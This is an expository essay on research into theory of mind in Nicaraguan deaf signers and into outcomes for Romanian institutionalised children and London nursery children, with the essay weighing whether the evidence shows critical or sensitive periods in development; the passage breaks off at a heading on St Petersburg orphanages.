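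For the false-belief test, Gagne and Coppola used a procedure that Jennie Pyers had designed to need almost no words. Participants first fell for two illusions themselves. In one, they saw plates holding one, two and four cookies, and the experimenter asked with gestures which plate was best. Everyone chose the plate of four, then tried to eat a cookie from it and discovered that all four were fake. When the experimenter asked again, everyone chose the plate of two.

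For the other illusion, the experimenter set out paper, a glass, a padlock and a candle, and handed participants one tool at a time to match with an object. A pen went with the paper, and a jug of water with the glass. The experimenter then handed over a matchbox, which participants matched with the candle. When they opened it to light the candle, they found a key. The experimenter replaced the objects with similar ones, such as a lockbox for the padlock, and repeated the task to check that participants now matched the matchbox with the lock.

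In the second half of the test, a member of the research team came in and pretended to be new to the game. The experimenter had indicated that this person had not seen it before. Participants marked on a laminated sheet what they expected the newcomer to choose, and earned five córdobas for each correct prediction, up to about $2.75. They practised by predicting which stickers the newcomer would pick, which also reminded them that tastes differ. To pass the false-belief questions, they had to predict that the newcomer would choose the plate of four cookies and match the matchbox with the candle, as they had done themselves earlier.

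| Group | First language | Average schooling | Passed cookies | Passed matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | None | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | New sign language, from age 2 to 5 | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled hearing speakers | Spanish, from birth | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Everyone who failed answered as if the newcomer knew what they themselves knew, predicting that the newcomer would choose the plate of two real cookies or match the matchbox with the lock. They had not forgotten the trick, because someone who had forgotten it would have judged by appearances and given the right answer. Once the newcomer had discovered the fake cookies, all participants correctly predicted that the newcomer would switch to the plate of two.

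Begby objects that a score so far below chance is suspicious in itself. But people who answer from their own knowledge, ignoring the newcomer's ignorance, will be wrong every time, so one would expect them to score zero, below what guessing would produce. It remains unclear why the participants answered that way.

### Signers who gained words for thinking

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, provide stronger evidence that language itself makes a difference, because they tested the same people twice. They studied adults from the first cohort and younger people who had learned a richer form of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Participants described short videos so that the researchers could see how often they used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. They also completed picture stories. Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts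 Tied to Language Proficiency* describes one in which two boys put a toy under a bed, and one boy moves it after the other leaves. Participants chose between a picture of the returning boy looking under the bed and one of him looking in the new place.

At first, the older signers used few mental-state signs and did not show an understanding of false belief. Two years later, according to Tager-Flusberg (2011) in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, many had learned such signs from younger people and now passed. Childhood schooling cannot explain this change because it was the same at both tests. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language drives the development of a mature theory of mind, over and above social experience. But the signers must have talked with others to learn the new signs, so the study cannot separate the effects of vocabulary and conversation. Practice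 with the test may also have helped.

The homesigner study's results are hard to reconcile with this improvement. Five of its six first-cohort signers had taken the same cookie and matchbox test about ten years earlier, in Pyers's doctoral research, and had not improved since. Gagne and Coppola suggest that the first cohort's language had too few verbs such as "believe" and "know" to support further progress. This suggestion does not explain why other members of the cohort improved as they learned such signs. The five may have learned fewer of them, or the gains may have been limited to certain tasks. Gagne and Coppola say that the earlier improvement did not extend to every type of false-belief task.

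Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested whether the age at which people first have access to a language affects their understanding of false beliefs. They studied 22 deaf people in Bluefields, on Nicaragua's eastern coast, who had learned to sign from fluent adults. In one picture, a boy is fishing and reeds hide the end of his line. The participant covered the boy's eyes with a hand, lifted a flap to reveal an old boot on the hook, and chose the picture that belonged in the boy's thought bubble. The right answer was a fish. Of the eleven people who had started signing by the age of ten, ten passed both false-belief trials, compared with four of the eleven who had started later. Years of signing did not predict who passed.

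Morgan and Kegl took age ten as the dividing line from earlier research on language, but their individual results do not show a sharp break there. The three people who had started signing at 12 or 13 all failed, while three who had started at 14 and one who had started at 29 passed. One of those who failed had been signing for fourteen years. The late starters who passed, along with the adults who improved in the other study, count against a critical period that closes in childhood and fit a sensitive period better.

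The same participants also watched and retold a cartoon about a moral dilemma. A rich woman drops a bundle of banknotes, and Mr Koumal struggles over whether to keep it, while a devil and an angel act out his temptations. Fluent signers mentioned eight mental states in their retellings. Early learners mentioned 6.55 of these on average and late learners 5.64, a difference too small to be reliable. Five of the eight people who had failed the false-belief task still mentioned six or seven, including desires, doubts and decisions. They mostly left out the woman's ignorance of her loss and the trick a beggar later uses to take the money.

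People can therefore follow much of a moral conflict even if they fail a false-belief task. They may still misjudge cases that depend on what somebody did not know, such as whether someone stole a bag or took it by mistake. Morgan and Kegl did not ask whether Mr Koumal ought to return the money, so the retellings are little evidence of the participants' moral judgement and no evidence of how the participants themselves behave.

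### What four homesigners can establish

The fairest comparison for the homesigners is with the hearing adults who had also barely been to school. The first-cohort signers had both a shared language and about ten more years of education than the homesigners, so either could explain why they did better. But with only four homesigners and eight hearing adults, chance can easily distort the comparison. Four of the twelve passed the cookie question. If language made no difference and those passes fell at random, all four homesigners would fail about 14 per cent of the time (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9)). For the matchbox question, which three people passed, the figure is about 25 per cent. The difference is therefore weak evidence on its own, and is persuasive mainly because it agrees with the other studies of deaf people.

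Begby argues that the hearing adults, who served as the control group, did badly enough to invalidate the experiment. They were ordinary working adults with a full command of Spanish, yet many did worse than one would expect of a five-year-old. He thinks lack of schooling is a poor explanation, since most five-year-olds have had little schooling either. Gagne and Coppola reply that children in societies without writing also do less well on such tests, and that even educated adults make mistakes on some of them. They also suggest that people who spend nearly all their time with relatives and neighbours have less need to work out what a stranger believes.

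This reply may well be right, but it makes the homesigners' failure harder to interpret. If someone who has spoken Spanish since infancy can fail because of an unfamiliar game or a narrow social circle, a homesigner can fail for the same reasons. The test measures more than an understanding of belief, so nobody can tell how much of the homesigners' difficulty came from their lack of language.

The experimenters may also have influenced the answers. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they could not have seen, such as that someone is running down the corridor. Gagne and Coppola acknowledge that such experiences may lead deaf participants to overestimate what hearing people know. A homesigner who assumed that the hearing newcomer had found out about the fake cookies would predict the plate of two, as all four did. Repeating the test with a deaf newcomer would help rule this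 out.

A larger study in Peru gave only partial support. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, gave the same tasks to 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22, with zero to sixteen years of language experience. Almost all of them passed the photograph task, but only seven passed the cookie question and eleven the matchbox question. Participants who were older and had more language experience were more likely to pass the cookie question, but language experience did not predict success on the matchbox question. The matchbox question was the harder of the two in Nicaragua but the easier in Peru, which is another indication that these questions measure something besides the understanding of belief. The study's title goes further than these results, which link language experience to only one of the two questions.

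### Whether the tests understate deaf people's understanding

Begby's main argument is that psychologists describe theory of mind as essential for communication and mature relationships, yet report that their deaf participants communicate and get on with people normally in everyday life. Homesigners make eye contact before they gesture, check whether the other person has understood, and repeat or change a gesture that fails. Begby thinks this requires a good grasp of what other people know. If so, failing the test is poor evidence of a social deficit, and reporting one risks stigmatising people who already face many obstacles.

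Some researchers who believe that language matters agree with part of this. Morgan and Kegl saw that participants who failed the tests talked every day about beliefs and desires with those who passed, and they do not conclude that people who fail lack a theory of mind. Tager-Flusberg also distinguishes the ability to pass these tests from theory of mind as a whole. But she thinks that a lack of mental-state language makes it harder to predict what people will do, to gossip and to follow a complicated film.

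Begby is right that the tests do not measure social ability in general, but his examples do not show that homesigners understand false belief. Someone can repeat a gesture because the other person looks puzzled, without working out what that person mistakenly believes. Noticing where people are looking, what they want and how they feel is enough for most ordinary encounters. Understanding false belief matters in the rarer cases where someone acts confidently on a mistake. Begby replies that this may leave a supposed ability that only the test can detect. Observing homesigners when someone around them is deceived or misinformed would be a good way to find out whether it can be detected outside the test.

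Begby also argues that the studies contradict one another. Only 35 per cent of Peterson and Siegal's sample, who were aged 8 to 13, passed, but nearly all of Morgan and Kegl's early learners did. The gap remains among children of similar age, since all five early learners aged 8 to 11 passed. But the early learners had fluent adult signers at their school and answered by choosing pictures, so they differed from Peterson and Siegal's Australian children in experience and in the test they took. The findings on vocabulary and age also conflict less than they seem to. Morgan and Kegl's participants who failed could describe many mental states, but they tended to leave out ignorance and deception, which are the closest to false belief.

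Researchers have tested in several ways whether deaf children fail only because they struggle with the wording of the tests. Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, used thought pictures in two studies, with 100 and 39 participants. Late signers still did worse after the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and executive functioning, the skills people use to control their attention and hold back a first response.

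Eye-tracking studies test children without asking them questions. In 2012 Meristo and colleagues showed a film to ten deaf toddlers from hearing families and ten hearing toddlers, all about two years old. A cat watches a mouse run through a Y-shaped tunnel and hide in a box by one of the two exits. While the cat is away, the mouse moves to the other box. When the cat returns and enters the tunnel, a child who understands its mistake should look towards the exit by the first box. Meristo and Surian report that all ten hearing toddlers looked there first and none of the deaf toddlers did. When the cat had not been misled, eight of the ten children in each group looked first at the correct exit, so the deaf toddlers had no general trouble following the film.

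Later studies scored where children looked, from −1 (only at the wrong exit) to +1 (only at the right one). Nine deaf children of deaf parents averaged 0.47, which was not reliably different from hearing children's average of 0.69. Thirteen deaf children with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly, averaged −0.29, not reliably different from chance. In another study, eight children with implants did better than chance when answering spoken questions about false beliefs, but not when researchers recorded where they looked. If language demands had been hiding an ability the children already had, one would expect the opposite result.

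These results make it unlikely that the wording of the questions explains all of the difficulty. But the samples are tiny, and every eye-tracking study of deaf children in Meristo and Surian's review came from Meristo's own group. Other laboratories have often failed to replicate the original findings that hearing infants anticipate false beliefs. In 2011 Tager-Flusberg expected deaf Nicaraguan adults who failed the explicit tests to look to the right place when nobody asked them anything. The deaf toddlers did not look to the right place, but they had had only two years to watch other people, compared with about thirty for the homesigners.

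## The Bucharest foster care trial and the Romanian adoptees in Britain

Unlike homesigners, whose relatives respond to them but share no full language with them, children in Romania's state institutions were cared for by shift workers who had little time to respond to any one child. Two long studies followed such children into adulthood. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned some children to foster families, and those children went on to have higher IQs and fewer signs of disturbed attachment than those not chosen. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children adopted by British families. Those who had spent more than six months in an institution often had lasting social difficulties, while those who had left sooner mostly did not. Both studies are well-known evidence for sensitive periods, but neither can fully separate the effect of the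 age at which children left from the effect of how long they had been deprived.

### How the trial worked

The trial began in 2001. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023), which pools nearly twenty years of its results, describes the design. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with conditions that severely compromise development, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. This left 136 children between 6 and 31 months old, whose parents had abandoned them at birth or soon afterwards. The researchers assigned them at random by drawing slips of paper from a hat, keeping siblings together. Half were to go to foster families, and the other half would receive "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection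 by social enrichment* explains that the team also recruited a comparison group from Bucharest's paediatric clinics, made up of 72 children of similar age who had always lived with their own families.

The trial tested unusually good foster care. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest at the time, so the team set up its own network of 56 families. Social workers supported the foster parents, helped them understand how life in the institution had affected a child's behaviour, and encouraged them to commit to the child.

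The trial has been controversial because half of the children stayed in institutions. The researchers point out that the child protection authorities made all later placement decisions, and that no child remained in an institution solely because of the study.

Random assignment avoids the selection bias that arises when families choose which children leave. Every child had the same chance of a foster family, so the two groups should differ only by luck in their health at birth, their mothers' drinking during pregnancy, and everything else that nobody recorded. At the start, the groups were similar in growth, cognitive ability and the share of their lives spent in institutions. The comparison with children from the clinics can still be biased, because those children's mothers may have had healthier pregnancies and the children may have eaten better from the beginning.

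### Comparing children by their original assignment

The two groups' living arrangements became less distinct over time. As Romania reformed its child protection system, all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved to some kind of family by age 18, and 37 of the 65 foster children whom the team followed had left their original foster family. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, the share of life that children had spent in institutions by about age twelve ranged from 4 to 100 per cent, though it still differed between the groups.

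The researchers nevertheless compared the children by their original random assignment, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. Grouping them by where they ended up would have reintroduced the selection bias that randomisation had removed. For instance, a child with severe behaviour problems may be more likely both to lose a foster placement and to do badly later, whatever the quality of the care.

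This approach measures only how much assignment to a foster family at about 22 months helped, given everything that happened to both groups afterwards. The result will usually understate the benefit of family care itself. Suppose family life raises a score by ten points, every child in the foster group gains those ten points, and six in ten of the care-as-usual children later gain them too. The groups will then differ by only four points on average. In Bucharest, the children who moved to families later probably gained less than those who moved early, so nobody knows how much the difference shrank.

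### What foster care changed

The pooled analysis combines 7,088 scores from 130 of the children, collected when they were between 30 months and 18 years old. It gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. For the first three outcomes in the table, a positive number means the foster group did better. The other outcomes are symptoms, so a negative number means the foster group did better.

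| Outcome | Foster care minus care as usual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Brain electrical activity (alpha power) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Reactive attachment symptoms | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Aggression, defiance and similar problems | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
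| Attention deficit and hyperactivity | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

An effect of 0.39 means the average child in the foster group had a higher IQ than roughly 65 per cent of the care-as-usual group. The largest effect was on reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom seeks comfort from a carer or responds to it. Children with disinhibited social engagement approach strangers as if they knew them well.

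Most of these benefits were about the same size at every age. The effect on attachment symptoms was larger in early childhood, and the effect on aggression and defiance appeared only in adolescence. Carers reported the attachment symptoms, and foster parents may describe a child more favourably than institution staff do. This bias could have inflated the largest effect in the table, but it could not have produced the gains in IQ and growth, which researchers measured directly.

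Levin and colleagues studied social communication in the same children. Healio's *Abandoned, institutionalized children at greater risk for autism* (2015) reports their results for 117 children who had lived in institutions. Carers filled in the Social Communication Questionnaire, a checklist of autism symptoms. These children had many more symptoms than children who had never lived in an institution, but those assigned to foster care had fewer than those assigned to care as usual, especially in social communication. Five of the 117 met the criteria for autism. PsyPost reports that three of the five were in the care-as-usual group and two in the foster care group, and that none of 100 comparison children met the criteria. These numbers are too small to show whether foster care prevents autism.

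At age twelve, 56 per cent of the trial's foster group were functioning well in at least six of seven areas of life, compared with 23 per cent of the care-as-usual group.

### The Bucharest children on the edge of adulthood

Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 of the children again at eighteen. The foster group had an average IQ of 73.5 and the care-as-usual group 64.7. After statistical adjustment, the difference was nine points, with a 95 per cent interval from about one to seventeen. The largest gain was in verbal comprehension, at eleven points. The children who had never lived in an institution had an average IQ of about 95.

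Foster care therefore closed only part of the gap. The absolute scores call for some caution because Humphreys and colleagues used a children's test that has no norms for eighteen-year-olds. They also warn that the children from the clinics are not a true control group, since prenatal care and early nutrition may have differed between the groups.

Humphreys and colleagues then asked how foster care had raised IQ. When the children were toddlers, researchers had filmed them with their preferred carers for 90 minutes and rated how sensitive and stimulating the carers were. These ratings accounted for 49 per cent of the effect on IQ, and how securely the child was attached at 42 months accounted for 71 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because good care and secure attachment overlap. This analysis is weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody assigned carers to be more or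 less sensitive, and a bright, responsive toddler may draw better care.

The newest follow-up, described in Hedrih's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (2026), measured practical and social skills. Megan Hare and colleagues assessed 93 of the original 136 children at an average age of nearly nineteen, along with 41 young people who had never been institutionalised. According to SRCD's *Effects of Early Adversity Last Into Young Adulthood*, a conference programme, they used the Vineland scales, which cover communication, socialisation and daily living. The foster group scored at the level of a typical 15.2-year-old and the care-as-usual group at that of a typical 12.5-year-old. The benefit of foster care was clearest in communication and socialisation, but both groups were well behind the young people raised at home.

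Hare and colleagues also found that the quality of care at ages twelve and sixteen helped explain the difference between the groups. Two staff members who knew the families rated that care, and they may have rated a home higher because the teenager was doing well.

A test of what adolescents know about supportive relationships gave a less encouraging result. In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (2025), Hare, Psouni and colleagues asked 121 sixteen-year-olds to make up stories from lists of twelve words that suggested a problem, such as a maths test that had gone badly or a best friend moving away. Coders who did not know the children's histories scored each story from one to seven, giving high scores when a parent or friend noticed the trouble, offered comfort and helped to solve it. Adolescents who had never lived in an institution averaged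 4.15, and those who had lived in one averaged 3.69. The foster group scored 3.79 and the care-as-usual group 3.60, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations that could easily be chance.

Someone could learn from friends, school or television how such stories go, and still not turn to anyone when hurt. The test measures something different from attachment, so its results do not conflict with the large effect on attachment symptoms. Most of the care-as-usual children had also lived in families by age sixteen, so their scores are not evidence of what a child can learn in an institution alone.

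In the same study, care at ages eight and twelve predicted the stories better than care before age five did. This suggests that early care does not permanently fix what a person expects of others. But the researchers rated care from films at 30 and 42 months and from staff members' general impressions from 54 months onwards, so the later ratings may have captured more of each child's life.

### The adoptees who came to Britain

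The English and Romanian Adoptees study began after the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at the end of 1989, when British families adopted children from Romanian institutions. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, followed 165 of these children to the ages of 22 to 25, along with 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom who had not been deprived. The Romanian children arrived aged between two weeks and 43 months. Most had lived in filthy conditions with too little food, hardly any individual care and very little to do. Their new families were mostly well off and stable, and only one adoption broke down.

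The researchers divided the Romanian adoptees into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent longer. The first group had few problems at any age and looked much like the British adoptees. The second group had persistently high rates of autism symptoms, disinhibited social engagement, and inattention and overactivity. Emotional problems were no more common in the second group than in the other two at age six, but were three to four times as common by adulthood. About a fifth of the second group (15 people) had no problem at any assessment.

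IQ followed a different course. At age six, an IQ below 80 was much more common among the long-stay children than among the British adoptees. By adulthood the groups no longer differed. About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then, although the researchers found no sign that those with the worst problems were more likely to leave.

Some of the adult outcomes were as follows.

| Outcome | British adoptees | Under six months | Over six months |
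|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualifications beyond GCSE, the exams taken at sixteen | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Significant use of mental health services, ages 15 to 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

### An autism-like pattern

A minority of the long-stay adoptees developed what the psychiatrist Michael Rutter called quasi-autism. Rodriguez-Perez, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Autism Arising Following Severe Institutional Deprivation?*, count 26 such people among 101 adoptees with more than six months of deprivation. Twenty of them reached clinical thresholds at age four or six, and the rest scored high on a questionnaire at eleven.

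At four, these children differed from autistic children who had not been deprived. They communicated more flexibly and approached people unusually often. Many were preoccupied with particular objects, such as watches, light switches or new £10 notes. Most were girls, whereas boys usually outnumber girls in autism. Some symptoms faded between four and six, which led Rutter's team to expect the condition to pass.

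For most of the children it did not. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues compared the group with autistic young people from London who had grown up outside institutions. At eleven, the London group had more symptoms of every kind, but at fifteen the two groups no longer differed reliably. The similarity at fifteen is tentative because the London groups had only 21 and 24 young people. The adoptees' communication problems mostly concerned how they expressed themselves, while their difficulties with social give-and-take were milder and declined over time. The adoptees nevertheless had good relationships with their parents and were satisfied with their lives.

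Autism was much rarer in Bucharest, with five cases among 117 children. The adoptee figure includes people identified by questionnaire alone, which explains part of the difference. The Bucharest researchers had also excluded children with any of several medical conditions before the trial. But the adoptees had lived in institutions in the late 1980s, when hunger and neglect were extreme, and that deprivation may have mattered as much as the lack of a steady carer.

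### Friendliness towards strangers

Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2018), in *Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation*, asked parents whether the young adults were too friendly with strangers, asked intrusive questions, stood too close, or revealed too much about themselves. Of 72 long-stay adoptees, 21 met the criteria, about six times the rate among adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution. During a single visit, interviewers who had never met the participants saw such behaviour in 41 per cent of the 21 and in about 1 per cent of those with little or no deprivation.

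This behaviour was once classified as an attachment disorder because a child without a special carer was thought to treat everyone alike. The evidence from the adoptees fits that theory poorly. At six, 53 per cent of the children who behaved this way were securely attached to their adoptive parents, compared with 79 per cent of the others. By adulthood, their relationships with their parents were about as secure as anyone else's. A child can therefore form a close bond after leaving an institution and still be unable to judge how to behave with a stranger.

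Kennedy and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was largely harmless in itself. The over-friendly adults were as satisfied with their lives as the other adoptees, and some had found jobs in sales where their openness was useful. Two-thirds of the over-friendly adults were unemployed, but the link with unemployment disappeared once the researchers accounted for IQ and other problems, especially attention deficits. However, a group of 21 is too small to rule out moderate harm. The over-friendly adults also scored higher on callous-unemotional traits, meaning little guilt or concern for others. Foster care in Bucharest had a less clear effect on these traits than on attachment.

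Many of the long-stay adoptees had difficulty with friendships, whether or not they were over-friendly. Kennedy and colleagues had information on 59 of them, of whom 34 had marked problems with friendships, compared with 20 of 81 people with little or no deprivation. Later relationships evidently suffer as well as the earliest ones, though an adult may lose friends because of inattention or odd conversation as well as a lack of early care.

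### Whether these studies reveal a sensitive period

In both studies, children who left institutions earlier tended to do better. In Bucharest, each month's delay in foster placement was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at eighteen. A year's delay would correspond to roughly ten points, but the uncertainty ranges from almost nothing to about twenty. The trial assigned children to foster care at random, but did not randomize their age at placement. Some healthier children may have left the institutions before the trial began, so the older children still there may have been those whom nobody had taken.

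A child's age on leaving an institution is also almost impossible to separate from the length of deprivation, because nearly all of these children entered in the first months of life. In the adoptee study, researchers even calculated the duration of deprivation from the child's age on arrival in Britain, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*.

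A child who leaves an institution at five months will do better than one who leaves at twenty-five if deprivation is especially harmful during a window in the first two years, and also if every month of deprivation does equal harm at any age. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to compare children deprived for the same length of time at different ages, such as in the first year and the third. The Czech twins come close, since their worst deprivation began after infancy and they recovered, but they were only two boys and had each other. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap prevented them from examining sensitive windows in any detail, and King's College London said the same when it announced their results.

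The length of time a child has spent in the new family is a further complication. At 42 months, a child who moved at ten months has had 32 months of family life, more than two and a half times the 12 months of a child who moved at thirty months. At sixteen years, they have had 182 and 162 months, a difference of only about an eighth. If time in a family is what helps, the advantage of moving early should shrink as children grow up, whereas the difference would last if a sensitive period had closed for good. In the pooled analysis, the association between age at placement and the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity weakened from −0.23 at 42 months to −0.18 at eight years and −0.09 at sixteen, when it was no longer reliable.

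The trial's researchers reply that this does not justify waiting. Every child in the foster group had a family by 33 months, which is early by most definitions, so the trial cannot show what happens to children who move at five or ten. They also suggest that later experiences may have diluted the effect of earlier ones. Both points are fair, but neither proves that there is a window within the first 33 months.

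### Cut-off ages

Published age cut-offs vary with the outcome. The adoptee researchers used six months for most problems, and the Bucharest team used twenty months for good functioning at age twelve. Others give two years for secure attachment. Different abilities could have different sensitive periods, but a steady decline with age can also produce all these cut-offs.

Suppose children move to families at ages spread evenly between 6 and 33 months, and each month's delay lowers their score on some test by one point. With a cut-off at 12 months, the early group moved at 9 months on average and the late group at 22.5, so their scores differ by 13.5 points. With a cut-off at 20 months, the average ages are 13 and 26.5 months, and the gap is again 13.5 points. Every possible cut-off gives the same gap, even though nothing special happens at any age. In real data, chance makes one gap look larger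 than the rest, and a researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing the results may mistake that gap for evidence of a sensitive period.

Among the Bucharest foster children, 79 per cent of those placed before twenty months were functioning well at age twelve, compared with 46 per cent of those placed later. ACAMH, an association for professionals in child and adolescent mental health, drew on this result to recommend giving priority to placement before twenty months. Placing children earlier is sensible, since nobody has found any benefit in keeping infants in institutions. But those percentages do not show that a child placed at nineteen months will do much better than one placed at twenty-one.

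The six-month cut-off has stronger support. Kennedy and colleagues defend it because risk in the adoptees jumped between six and twelve months of deprivation and was equally low in the two groups with less. However, the researchers had already found that jump in the same children, so using the cut-off again at later ages does not test it independently. The under-six-month group also included 21 children who had come from their own homes and had never been in an institution. Nor do all the adult outcomes show a jump. Use of mental health services rises from 10 to 23 to 43 per cent across the three groups, which looks more like a gradual increase, although the difference between the first two could be chance. Even a real jump could mean that children can withstand about six months of severe deprivation, at whatever age it happens.

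The IQ results are the best evidence against a critical period, at least for IQ. The adoptees with more than six months of deprivation had average IQs in the nineties as adults, while the Bucharest foster group averaged 73.5. The two studies used different tests, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But most of the adoptees grew up in prosperous families that stayed together, whereas more than half of the Bucharest foster children lost their first foster home. Within the Bucharest foster group, adolescents who had stayed with their original foster family scored higher on a combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity than those who had moved. The disruption may have held the others back, though families may also have found it harder to keep children with more difficulties.

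The social problems lasted longer, but they may not be permanent either. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that adoptees who had received more psychological therapy and special educational support in childhood improved more in autism symptoms, attention, disinhibited behaviour and IQ between age eleven and adulthood. Because the study did not assign this help at random, the families who obtained it may have differed in other ways. If the finding is right, these difficulties fit a sensitive period better than a critical one.

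### Selection, hunger and the months before birth

Children who stayed longer may have done poorly for other reasons. Families may have chosen the healthiest children first, those who stayed were underfed for longer, and some may have been harmed before birth.

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues answer the first by pointing out that most of the children could leave only once the regime fell, so their age at adoption depended largely on how old they were at that moment. Families' choices are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between short and long stays. Families could still choose among the children available, but if they picked the healthiest of the older ones, the study would understate the damage. Deaths could have had a similar effect. By some estimates, infections killed 40 per cent of the children in these institutions each winter, and the researchers suggest that the survivors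 were tougher than average. But the illnesses that killed some children may have left others with lasting harm.

The researchers know little about the mothers' smoking, drinking or stress during pregnancy. They argue that the effects of long stays are much larger than those usually found for such exposures, and that birthweight, a rough sign of prenatal health, did not differ reliably between the two Romanian groups. But 33 per cent of the long-stay group and 22 per cent of the short-stay group had a low birthweight, and samples of this size could easily miss a real difference. More reassuringly, the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for birthweight. They also found no difference in a small set of genes linked to developmental problems, but testing so few genes cannot rule out a difference in inherited risk.

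Hunger is harder to rule out as a cause in the adoptee study because the same institutions deprived children of both food and attention. The Bucharest trial partly addresses this problem, since random assignment spread earlier malnutrition evenly between the groups, but foster families may still have fed the children better afterwards. Humphreys and colleagues found that attachment security and the quality of care accounted for the gain in IQ, while height, weight and head circumference did not. This favours relationships over food as the explanation, but some deficiencies, such as a shortage of iron, can affect the brain without stunting growth.

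Humphreys and colleagues also say that they cannot rule out better schools or neighbourhoods as explanations for the benefit. A foster family gave a child a steady carer, conversation, toys, meals and a street to play in together. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that replacing institutional care with family care helps, but only indirect evidence that the responsive adult made the difference.

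## Well-staffed nurseries, retrained orphanages and children raised by each other

Some institutions, unlike those in Romania, withheld only part of what a family provides. Residential nurseries in London offered books, toys and conversation, but the staff kept changing. The children developed normal language and intelligence, yet many still had trouble with friends at sixteen. In St Petersburg, researchers trained orphanage staff to respond to the children and, in one orphanage, also reduced the number of carers each child had. Social skills improved fastest in the orphanage with both changes, though food and medical care stayed the same. Six small children from the Terezín concentration camp had relied mainly on one another. They looked after each other devotedly but bit and spat at the adults who took them in. The children in these studies were not randomly assigned, so each result could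 have other explanations.

In 2001 the psychologist Megan Gunnar divided institutions into three levels (described in Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and Sonuga-Barke, 2011). The worst fail to meet children's needs for health care, food, stimulation and relationships. Those in the middle provide adequate food and health care but too little stimulation and no real relationships. The best provide all of these except a lasting relationship with the same carers. On this scale, the Romanian institutions of around 1990 belong at the bottom, ordinary St Petersburg orphanages in the middle and the London nurseries at the top.

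The scale is rough because most descriptions of institutions come from brief impressions. Robert McCall, in *Research Practice and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* (2011), puts the London nurseries in the same class as the St Petersburg orphanages, although the London children had much more conversation.

### London nurseries with plenty of talk and changing staff

The psychologists Barbara Tizard and Jill Hodges followed 65 children who had entered residential nurseries before they were six months old and stayed until they were at least two, according to Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)*. Some were then adopted, others went back to a birth parent, and the rest stayed in institutions. Staff turnover was high, and Seneca Learning, an exam-revision site, says that nursery policy also discouraged close relationships between staff and children. The average child had had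 about two dozen caregivers by the age of two and about fifty by four and a half.

At two, the nursery children were slightly behind other London children, mainly in speech, but they caught up. Tizard and Judith Rees reported in 1974 that those still in the nurseries at four and a half had an average IQ of about 105 and no sign of delayed language. Tizard also compared the nurseries and found that children understood language better where the staff's talk was more informative.

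Their relationships developed less well. Staff said that about 70 per cent of the children still in the nurseries at four and a half did not care deeply about anyone. Tizard found that such a childhood did not do the irreparable damage many people expected, according to The Therapeutic Care Journal's *'Adoption: A Second Chance' by Barbara Tizard*. By the age of eight, the adopted children had formed good attachments to their new parents, according to the school notes *Attachment*. Children who had returned to their birth families had weaker attachments and more behaviour problems.

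At sixteen, the adopted teenagers were about as attached to their parents as teenagers who had always lived at home. Those who had returned to their birth families were less attached. Outside the family, both groups sought more attention from adults than the comparison teenagers did, had more difficulties with peers, and had fewer close friends.

These children did not leave the nurseries until they were at least two, so their later attachments are evidence against a critical period for attachment that closes at two. Their difficulties with friends are harder to explain. Both groups had these difficulties despite very different later homes, which suggests a shared cause. It could have been the lack of lasting relationships in the nursery, but both groups, unlike the comparison teenagers, had also been born to parents who could not keep them and had gone through a major move in early childhood.

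The sample had also shrunk by age sixteen, to 31 of the original 65 nursery children, according to Revision World's *Social and Family Relationships of ex-institutional Adolescents*. Comparing the adopted children with those who went home does not isolate the effect of a better family, because adopters may have preferred the brighter or more affectionate children. Many birth parents were poorer than the adopters, or less sure that they wanted the child.

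The normal language and IQ scores are easier to interpret, because most of these weaknesses would have lowered them. A child evidently does not need a lasting relationship with one adult to learn to talk and reason by the age of four or five. But the nursery staff talked with the children and answered them, so the children had contingent interaction with a long series of people, and far more of it than a language model has in pretraining.

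### Retraining the staff in St Petersburg

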